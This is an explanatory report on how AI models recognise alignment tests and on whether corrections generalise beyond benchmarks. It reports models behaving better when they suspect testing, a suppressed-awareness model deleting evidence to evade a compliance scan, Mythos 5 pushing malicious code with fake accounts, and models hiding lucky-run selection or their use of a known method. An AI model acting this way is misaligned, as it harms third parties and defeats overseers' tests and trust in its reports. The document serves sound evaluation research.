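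To find out whether Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests without saying so, Anthropic's researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They compared an early version of the model, from after pretraining, with the final one. On tests of misconduct, several of the ten features whose activity had grown most were linked to fake or fictional content. The activity of these features hardly changed on ordinary documents. For the honeypot scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompt, so the model's own remarks about testing couldn't have caused the increase.

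They also exaggerated the difference between two models. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the researchers replaced Sonnet 4.5's scores with

Sonnet 4.5's score + α × (Sonnet 4.5's score − Sonnet 4's score)

With α at 0, the model is the ordinary Sonnet 4.5. With α at 1, it mentioned testing more often and earlier in its answers. In one scenario, it mentioned testing where the ordinary model had not, which suggests that the ordinary model had been close to mentioning it too.

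These experiments don't show whether recognition affected the model's conduct. For that, the researchers chose 14 internal directions that seemed related to it, such as the difference between "a fictional scenario" and "a real scenario". They pushed the model's activity away from one direction at a time and ran three sets of tests:

| Test | Ordinary model mentions testing | Misconduct, ordinary model | Highest misconduct with a direction suppressed | Misconduct, Sonnet 4 |
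|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypot prompts | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model say less often that it was being tested, and suppressing some of them increased misconduct. Suppressing ten random features had a smaller effect on how often the model said this and produced no misconduct, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the results.

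In one scenario, the model worked for a company that had been secretly sharing its techniques with students. A compliance scan was about to find the evidence, but the model could delete the files during maintenance without leaving a record. The unaltered model refused and didn't mention a test in its answer. When researchers suppressed an internal direction associated with testing, the model deleted the files. Recognising the test without saying so may therefore have contributed to the original refusal. But the altered model deleted the files without any reasoning about it, so the intervention may simply have impaired its thinking.

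Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it recognised tests, but that it was still at least as well behaved as its predecessors. The honeypot results support the second claim only weakly. With 100 prompts, the difference between its rate of 9% and Sonnet 4's 11% could easily be due to chance. The 9% is also the worst result from 14 attempts, which exaggerates the effect of suppressing recognition, although the interventions may have left some recognition in place, which would understate it.

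The other two tests are more convincing. On research sabotage, even the altered model misbehaved far less than Sonnet 4. On financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 seldom mentioned testing and behaved well whatever the researchers suppressed. The same interventions raised misconduct more in the early version of Sonnet 4.5 than in the final one, sometimes above Sonnet 4's level. Later training must have improved the model's conduct in some way that didn't depend on recognising tests.

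A model that behaves better when it recognises a test is not necessarily trying to deceive its developers. Anthropic points out that recognising a test could remind the model of its ethical principles. Real situations may not provide that reminder, so the model could still behave worse in them than it did in the test.

### Training on similar scenarios as a cause

Alexa Pan and Ryan Greenblatt (2025) argue that this recognition made Sonnet 4.5 look more aligned in tests than it was, and that training on such tests caused the recognition. Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios that resembled the honeypots, as the section on safety training described. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that if one process generates both the honeypots and the training examples, and its output differs from real use, a model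 can learn to tell them apart.

Anthropic's guess was similar. It wrote that it did not fully understand the cause, but expected it to be connected to its decision to extend safety training to behaviours like those in the tests. The timing fits this explanation, because the internal features grew after pretraining. Sonnet 4.5's web data ran to July 2025 and may have included articles about the blackmail tests, but those articles wouldn't by themselves explain growth after pretraining.

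Results from Claude Opus 4.5, a later model without such training, provide further support. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) compared a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 on the same scenarios. With reasoning switched on, Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. But the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training data.

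The best evidence for another cause comes from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. It examines reinforcement learning that improved the o3 model's abilities before the model had any safety training. The share of alignment test runs in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests.

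Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the broader term "metagaming" for reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, and it can be wrong about what earns a good grade. Metagaming increased on engineering tasks as well as alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

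Incentives seem to matter more. In one scenario, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would stop its release. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased during training, but it did not increase when they said that scoring below the threshold would stop its release. Working out how a task is graded can help a model earn reward on many kinds of task, so ordinary reinforcement learning could encourage such reasoning even without honeypots.

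Pan and Greenblatt's explanation is therefore plausible for Sonnet 4.5, but avoiding honeypot-like training data won't necessarily stop a model from recognising tests. A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies ran, would be to train two copies of a model on data that differs only in whether it includes such scenarios, then compare how often each copy recognises new tests.

### Anti-scheming training

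In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to stop o3 and o4-mini from scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They used deliberative alignment, which gives a model written rules and trains it to reason about them before it acts. They measured covert actions, such as withholding or distorting important information.

*Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a 30-fold reduction in scheming in both models. But during training the models also became more aware of their situation, including that they were being tested. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

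To separate the two, researchers altered the models' awareness of being tested. Covert behaviour increased when they removed this awareness and decreased when they added it, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from November 2025. Recognition therefore influences conduct, but these results don't show how much of the 30-fold reduction it explains. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a research newsletter, summarises the study as a substantial but incomplete success, in which some covert actions persisted and part of the gain came from recognition. A fuller answer would require comparing the models before and after training at the same level of recognition.

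Standard alignment training also had mixed effects on metagaming. OpenAI compared o3 late in its ability training with the version it released, and reports these changes in three scenarios:

| Scenario | Metagaming, before and after | Misconduct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The model has to solve an impossible coding task | 62.1%, 58.3% | – |
| A high score will stop the model's release | 23.5%, 54.5% | 1.7%, 10.8% |
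| The model can falsify a log to avoid a penalty | 54.9%, 2.7% | 95.2%, 0.7% |

In the second scenario, metagaming and misconduct both increased, so a model that pays more attention to grading doesn't always behave better. It can recognise that it is being tested but misjudge which answer the test rewards, or give more weight to the consequences for its release.

OpenAI doesn't yet know how to interpret the third scenario, although it looks like a great success. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons, or it may still reason about grading without writing it down. The second possibility is realistic because, in the Gemini training run that Google described, the model's reasoning mentioned reward hacking less often while signs of it in the solutions increased.

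Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. In separate samples, OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. These figures cover only what the models wrote and come from different models, so they aren't directly comparable with the test results. But if stated metagaming is anywhere near this rare, good behaviour that depends on it will seldom carry over from tests to real use.

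### Building more realistic tests

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by removing the features that reveal them. For its audits of Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had a second model reject implausible material from the auditor. With this filter, Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests about 25% less and misbehaved about 5% more, so the unfiltered audits had slightly understated its misconduct.

AISI went further and copied a real product. In its tests, the model played a research assistant inside an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. Souly and colleagues found that Petri, the auditing tool from the previous experiments, often invented suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They recorded the traffic between Anthropic's servers and its coding agent, Claude Code, then gave Petri the same tools and pattern of requests.

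They measured realism against AISI's own work:

1. They collected records of AISI staff using Claude Code for real tasks.
2. A model summarised those tasks, and the simulator ran them again. Any difference between these runs and the originals comes from the simulated environment, since the tasks are the same.
3. They ran the sabotage scenarios in the same simulator. If a model can identify these but not the simulated everyday tasks, the task itself must be giving the test away.

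The researchers counted how often models mentioned testing without being asked. They also asked models to identify tests, either by choosing the more test-like of two transcripts or by answering a question at the end of one. On everyday tasks, most models did worse than chance at telling real transcripts from simulated ones. The best, Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sonnet 4.5 rated the new simulator's transcripts as less test-like than the original Petri's in 74% of comparisons.

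Models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, often explaining that the situations were unusually sensitive and high-stakes. Souly and colleagues argue that this wouldn't invalidate a test if the same tasks came up in real use, because models would be just as suspicious of them there. But models probably don't do most of these tasks yet, so researchers have no real examples to compare with.

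Counting a model's statements about being tested is difficult because Petri can go back and try a different approach when the model becomes suspicious. The final version of the conversation will then contain less suspicion than the earlier ones, so AISI reports separate figures for the final version, any version and the average. The researchers also warn that going back may sometimes only produce a version in which the model is still suspicious but the auditor fails to notice.

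An earlier evaluation found no sabotage in the four models tested. UK AISI's 2026 update, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, again found none in four newer Claude models across 297 scenarios. But when asked, all four newer models could still reliably tell the scenarios from real use.

The update also introduced a test that starts in the middle of a task, after another model has begun to sabotage it. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. This test can distinguish between models that all behave perfectly when they start from scratch. But a model may never inherit such a task in real use, so AISI treats the results as less direct evidence.

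### AISI's replay of its July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the opposite happened in AISI's tests of hacking ability, when a model treated real people as part of a test. The model, Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had internet access. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

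Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas". To test whether it attacked because it thought these people were simulated, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) replayed the run in a simulator with no internet access and stopped it just before the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has already done. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the maintainer.

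After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

A developer who had only asked Mythos 5 questions would have concluded that it understood the limits and would respect them. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they would need details of the training to confirm this. Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear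 gap between what they said and what they did.

Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, never attacked. After reading its reasoning, the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested, which generally led models not to attack. Newer Anthropic models also showed more of this suspicion in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised the tests. Both may have contributed, and suppressing the recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, would help to separate their effects. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

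The effect of recognition depends on what the model concludes. Opus 5.5 seems to have held back because it suspected that someone was judging its conduct, whereas Mythos 5 justified attacking its targets on the grounds that they were simulated. Its evidence for this was often poor. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which any human programmer who uses Claude might have. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more often than any other model they tested.

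Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to dismiss misconduct in a simulation, even if the model correctly said that nothing was real, because some models also say that they are in a simulation during real use.

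## Testing on questions the system has not met

Developers can only find out whether a correction carries over by testing the model on new cases. These range from old questions with new numbers to problems that nobody has solved. Researchers developed most of these testing methods to measure ability, especially in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, but many also work for conduct. For the invented chatbot that gives in to users, the smallest change to the test would be to put different false claims into the 500 known prompts.

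A system can score lower on new cases for reasons other than overfitting. The new cases may be harder or less clear, the software around the model may handle them badly, or the difference may be due to chance. Developers can check by giving both tests to a system that can't have fitted the old one. If its score falls too, the new cases are probably harder. When developers test a correction, they can use the uncorrected version as this comparison system, which is another reason to compare gains instead of raw scores.

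### Altered versions of old questions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals. A model that remembers the originals but hasn't learned the method should do worse on these variants.

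Most of the 25 models did worse. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 88.0% to 82.1% and Mathstral 7B from 80.0% to 74.0%, although GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% and 94.9%). New names had less effect than new numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically. (Some of their figures are doubtful. Five base models have exactly the same score on the variants as the versions tuned to follow instructions, which looks like a copying error.)

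The evidence for a general decline is weaker than it looks, because the significance test treated each model's score on the original questions as exact, although it came from only 100 questions. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov object to this in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results would not be significant under the alternative test.

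Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only eight showed a significant change. Chance would produce about one, so some models probably did have trouble with the variants. But the trouble often seems to have come from arithmetic or the prompt rather than from memorising the original questions. The variants contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the effect in four of the eight models. For five of the eight, the effect was no longer significant with any of four other prompt formats.

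Mirzadeh and colleagues also added irrelevant details to the questions. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis over three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Two of the models wrongly subtracted those five from the total. With such details added, GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and Phi-3-mini's from 80.7% to 18.0%.

However, someone who mentions undersized fruit may want the model to leave it out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated the experiment in 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original set with irrelevant details isn't public, so Opus wrote 945 new questions of the same kind. On the full set, scores fell by almost the same amount as in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every question whose added detail might reasonably affect the answer, which left 117. On those, scores fell by only 0 to 2 points, within the margin of error.

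A test of 117 questions could miss a drop of three or four points, and GPT-5.5 may have kept the details that are easiest for language models to ignore. But a second, more lenient auditor kept about three times as many questions, and the drop on those was also too small to distinguish from zero. So most of the original effect probably came from ambiguous questions, at least for these three models.

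Newer models can still do much worse on altered questions. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added simulated typing errors to samples of 100 questions from older benchmarks. GPT-5.4's accuracy in its thinking mode fell by an average of 14.7 points. The paper concludes that reasoning amplifies the disruption, but a typing error can also damage the question, for example by making a key word unreadable. Researchers could test whether familiarity with the old questions plays any part by putting the same errors into newly written ones. If scores fell just as far, overfitting would not be the cause.

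*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the published physics questions but only 26% of new ones generated by a program. Fodor attributes the drop to contamination, which follows only if the two sets are equally hard. He also points out that a model can learn the form of a question as well as its numbers. A model that scores well on altered versions hasn't just memorised answers, but it may still have learned a method that works only for that benchmark.

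### Newly written questions of matched difficulty

Researchers can avoid this problem by having people write completely new questions, but then they have to make sure that the new questions are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K. They created GSM1k in four steps:

1. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems that needed a given number of steps and wrote new ones of the same length. They produced 2,108 problems without any help from language models.
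2. Other people solved each problem without seeing the intended answer. The researchers discarded the problem if the answers differed, which left 1,419.
3. A quality review reduced the number to 1,375.
4. The new answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, so the researchers removed problems until the two sets matched, which left 1,205.

The researchers then checked whether GSM1k matched GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems, but a test this small could miss a moderate difference in difficulty. The best check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out. They did about equally well on both sets. Both models were weak, though, so this check could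 miss differences that affect only stronger models.

Accuracy on the new GSM1k problems was up to 8 percentage points lower. Phi and Mistral models did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better. Even the overfitted models solved many of the new problems. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half.

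Exposure to the test explains only part of the gap. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's questions tended to have larger gaps. (The paper gives 0.36 both as the correlation and as its square, so exposure may account for either about 13% or 36% of the variation.) But one of the most overfitted models assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its reward model had passed on information about the correct reasoning. They also say that developers may have trained on similar problems or chosen between versions by their GSM8K scores. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but showed hardly any overfitting.

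Among the Mistral models, only the largest showed no sign of overfitting. The company seems unlikely to have protected just that one from contamination, so the researchers think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has seen the test.

### How many questions a comparison needs

If two separate tests have n questions each and a model's true accuracy on both is p, the 95% margin of error for the difference between its scores is

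1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

| Questions in each test | Margin at 50% accuracy | Margin at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.9 points | ±8.3 points |
| 500 | ±6.2 points | ±3.7 points |
| 2,100 | ±3.0 points | ±1.8 points |

If a model scores 52% on the old test and 47% on the new one, with 500 questions in each, the difference may be due to chance. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many questions. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 questions and GSM1k has 1,205, so for a model that scores 80%, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 3 points. An 8-point drop is well beyond chance, but a 2-point drop in a single model could be chance. A consistent drop across a family of models is stronger evidence than a drop in one model.

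To test whether a correction carried over, developers compare the gain on the known test with the gain on the new one, which requires scores for the old and new versions on both tests. If all four scores are independent and near 50%, the margin of error with 500 questions per test is about 9 points. Running both versions on the same questions reduces this margin, because questions that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. If the gain is small and only 20% of the questions are answered correctly by one version but not the other, the margin falls to about 5.5 points.

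Variants of one question don't count as separate questions. GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions but only 100 templates, and a model that can't solve one variant will probably fail on many of the other 49 from the same template. More variants give a better estimate of how a model does on those templates but reveal little about how it would do on other problems.

### Questions dated after training

A question that first appeared after developers finished collecting a model's training data can't have been in that data. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) regularly takes such questions from mathematics competitions, whose organisers have already checked that the problems are original. Soon after each competition, the researchers run the leading models on the problems with their developers' recommended settings and no further tuning. Software marks the numerical answers, and two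 human judges mark each proof.

GPT-5 had the highest average score, 91.3%, on four 2025 math competitions that asked for numerical answers to 130 problems in total. On AIME, an American school competition, it scored 95.0%, while the top 1% of human participants averaged 84.4%. The best models scored just under 40% on the proofs in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. All these models are now old. There were also strong signs that most leading models had seen the 2024 AIME problems, so even models that were very good at new competitions probably had inflated scores on older ones.

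A lower score on a later competition may only mean that the problems were harder that year. Human participants' results can help check this, and so can comparing models whose training data ends at different times. If all the models do worse on problems from the same date onward, the problems probably became harder. If each model does worse on problems published after its own training data ends, exposure to the earlier problems is the more likely cause.

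Competitions also have few problems. AIME has 30, and each model answers them four times. Balunovic and colleagues calculate their margins of error as if all 120 answers were independent, which gives about 5 points either way for a model that scores 90%. But if a model gets each problem right all four times or wrong all four times, there are only 30 independent results, and the margin for its performance on similar problems is nearly 11 points.

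Competition problems can be a good test for models released before the competition, but afterwards they can end up in the training data for new models. MathArena therefore marks the results of any model released after the competition.

### Private tests

Another option is to keep the questions secret. ARC Prize, which runs a series of reasoning benchmarks, has public, semi-private and fully private sets of tasks. According to its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it reports the best scores only on the semi-private and fully private sets, to reduce overfitting and contamination.

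Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the company that runs it, so few tests are completely secret. Zhang and colleagues had to send out their GSM1k questions this way. They thought companies were unlikely to train on the questions, but kept some unused ones in reserve in case they did. Developers can also overfit to secret questions if they repeatedly see their scores and adjust the system in response, as in the adaptive overfitting described earlier.

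Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't check results on private tests, and that the tests' creators may give some organisations special access. Such tests can also be expensive. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, needed a $500,000 prize fund to attract contributions.

One of the best-known private tests is Epoch AI's FrontierMath, for which mathematicians write new problems with numerical answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest level in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 later reached about 75%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98%.

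Fodor argued in 2025 that a private test like this could still reward clever guessing, because it checks only the final answer. He also doubted that problems that require deep insight from people necessarily require it from a language model. Both objections were fair, and a higher score doesn't resolve them. The proofs that AI models have since produced are stronger evidence against them, because a proof checker examines every step.

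### Unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the aim by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who had never seen the game, so a model can't get full marks by trying everything.

ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports that people could solve all the benchmark's games at launch, while leading models scored under 1%. That July, GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the low score to the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped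 the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, which raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize now reports results with both kinds of harness. The standard one is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September results, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the organisation's November results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*:

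| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The difference of about 30 points in November doesn't measure overfitting, because each model played the same games both times. It shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can learn these games but learns them less well when it has to rely on its own notes. OpenAI uses the adapted harness's memory features in its products too, so 100% is the more relevant figure for someone who wants to know how the model will perform there. The standard harness makes it easier to compare companies, and ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should manage with it. On that harness, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, more than GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

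The harness affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. At the highest reasoning setting with the adapted harness, the model needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of the levels.

Neither score shows how well the models handle unfamiliar situations in general. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. Developers could also have trained models on similar games in the months after the launch, and the private games would not reveal this if they were much like the public ones. Other new games provide a partial check. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude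 Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten rounds of a board game.

Developers who test a correction on new cases should use the same harness for the original and corrected models, and check that it suits both. Otherwise, a model that no longer has the beginning of a conversation could look like one whose correction failed to carry over.

### Matching a training method the models had not seen

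*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new method for improving a language model after pretraining. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique recently invented by humans in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to try out ideas, but no internet access.

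GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the starting method. But it also slowed training, and adjusting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from existing methods the model had access to. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Its gain was 2%, according to Owen's longer report of the same title (2026).

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned it only briefly in its write-up, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention it. This is the same selection bias as in the earlier example of 150 useless corrections, but here the models being tested introduced it. Epoch AI excluded these gains from its figures.

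The newer GPT-6 Astra did better, but its training data probably included the SDPO paper. It searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method from a partial version of SDPO, without mentioning this in its write-up. Its score therefore combines memory with research ability, and there is no good way to separate the two afterward. The right comparison would be a version of the model trained without the paper, but nobody outside OpenAI could make one.

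The newer models' results are still useful for testing whether a model can reproduce a gain when it already knows the method. Fable 5.1 also knew the method but gave up on it after several failed experiments, and neither newer model matched the original paper's result, so having the idea is not the only difficulty.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the models, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked well enough to publish, and most research ideas fail. A human team starting from the same point, with the same computing time, might not have matched SDPO either. The comparison also covers only one research problem, so the figures of 15% and 2% don't measure how good the models are at AI research in general.

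### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture open since the late 1970s. As Scott Aaronson explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the conjecture is an algebraic counterpart of the question of whether P equals NP. The permanent of a grid of numbers is like the determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers can work out the determinant quickly, and the proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can do the same for the permanent as the grid grows. The proof checker Lean can verify versions of both proofs.

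GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uneven results on new problems can be. According to OpenAI, it solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. But it scored 7.8% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, and its attempt to invent a training method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Testing it on only one of these tasks could have led someone to underestimate or overestimate what it can do beyond its training data.

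The harness explains part of the low game score. The difference between mathematics and AI research may have more to do with feedback. A proof is either right or wrong, and a model can often check its steps quickly. A new training method needs hours of experiments with noisy results, which makes it harder to tell a good idea from a lucky run. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports tests of agents on such work and also describes their poor performance as an unresolved bottleneck. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65% on a set of Epoch AI's everyday tasks, such as graphic design and planning research.

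We can't calculate a model's success rate on open problems from the solved ones alone, because companies choose which problems to try and have more reason to publish successes than failures. To measure it, researchers would have to list the problems in advance and report every attempt. A proof can also rely heavily on earlier human work, even if its final steps are new.

But a single correct proof shows that a model can solve at least one problem whose answer it couldn't have remembered, even if its benchmark scores are inflated. A model may have memorised part of SWE-bench and still be an excellent programmer, just as Phi-2 overfitted GSM8K and could still solve most of the new problems. Evidence of contamination is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't justify assuming that the model lacks the ability.

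Proofs are much less informative about corrections to a model's conduct. A model that can prove VP ≠ VNP may still give in when a user insists on something false, and developers cannot use a proof checker to test whether it has stopped. They have to test for faults like this with new conversations of matched difficulty, and with enough of them to detect the change they are looking for.

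## Making corrections and tests that generalise

When a correction fails on new cases, developers can change the training so that the model learns something broader, and they can also change how they use their tests so that the scores stay informative. Fairly direct evidence supports two changes to training: optimising several benchmarks at once, and training on answers that give fuller reasons. Researchers have tried two newer training changes only in small experiments.

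### Describing the judge during training

A model trained with a judge that rewards agreement learns to agree. Evaluation-conditioned training keeps the flawed judge but describes it in every training prompt, so the model can learn that this particular judge rewards agreement instead of learning to agree with everyone. When people later use the model, the prompt describes a better judge.

Harris, Corra and colleagues tried this on two problems in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026). In one, Qwen2.5 7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. If the answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for rejecting it and s points for approving it, where s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Each prompt gave s as a percentage of its maximum, labelled as the judge's "suggestibility". These labels ran from 33% to 100% in training and were set to 0% in the test.

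In the other experiment, Llama 3.1 8B learned from deliberately slanted answers to political questions. Each prompt named one of four editorial positions, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and the model answer was good only if the question suited that position. In the test, the label described an unbiased judge, and Claude Haiku 4.5 assessed whether the model treated requests from opposite sides equally well. For comparison, the researchers trained some copies without labels and others with shuffled labels:

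| Measure | Original model | Trained without labels | Shuffled labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on sums | 52.6% | 51.5% | 48.4% | 73.8% |
| Even-handed on politics | 82.0% | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% |

Correct labels helped in both cases and shuffled ones didn't, so the benefit came from the labels' content, not the extra text. On politics, though, the labels recovered less than half of what the slanted training had destroyed. A developer with the choice would have done better to skip that training, although the original model also refused more often. Harris and colleagues reply that the original never saw the biased data, so it can't show whether labels help when feedback is unavoidably flawed. That is fair, but the method improved on the original model only on the sums.

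The sums are also an easier case than they look. Whenever s was below 1, at labels up to about 67%, rejecting a wrong answer already scored higher than approving it. To do well at 0%, the model only had to continue a pattern from half of its training, rather than adapt to an unfamiliar kind of judge. Even so, three of the nine training runs failed to learn the pattern. The researchers also chose between saved versions of the model by testing them at a label of about 17%, which was in the range they had meant to hold out.

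Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a label can misdescribe the judge, but they think it is easier to describe one's feedback accurately than to give accurate feedback. The model may also interpret labels based on the real judges it has encountered and ignore a description of an ideal one, and they are unsure how serious this problem is. Another problem is that the good behaviour depends on the label. As the label rose towards 100%, the model approved more wrong answers, so anyone who can edit the prompt can bring the flattery back.

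### Training in several formats

Multi-format training addresses the narrower problem that a model may answer a question correctly in one format but incorrectly in another. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, took 11,842 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and rewrote them as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three wordings in each format. They kept all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set. They counted a question as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

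They fine-tuned GLM4-9B on different mixtures. The second and third rows of the table used the same number of training examples:

| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 12.1% | 47.7% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6% | 12.1% | 53.2% | 26.6% |
| 30% of questions in all formats | 90.4% | 17.0% | 51.6% | 30.7% |
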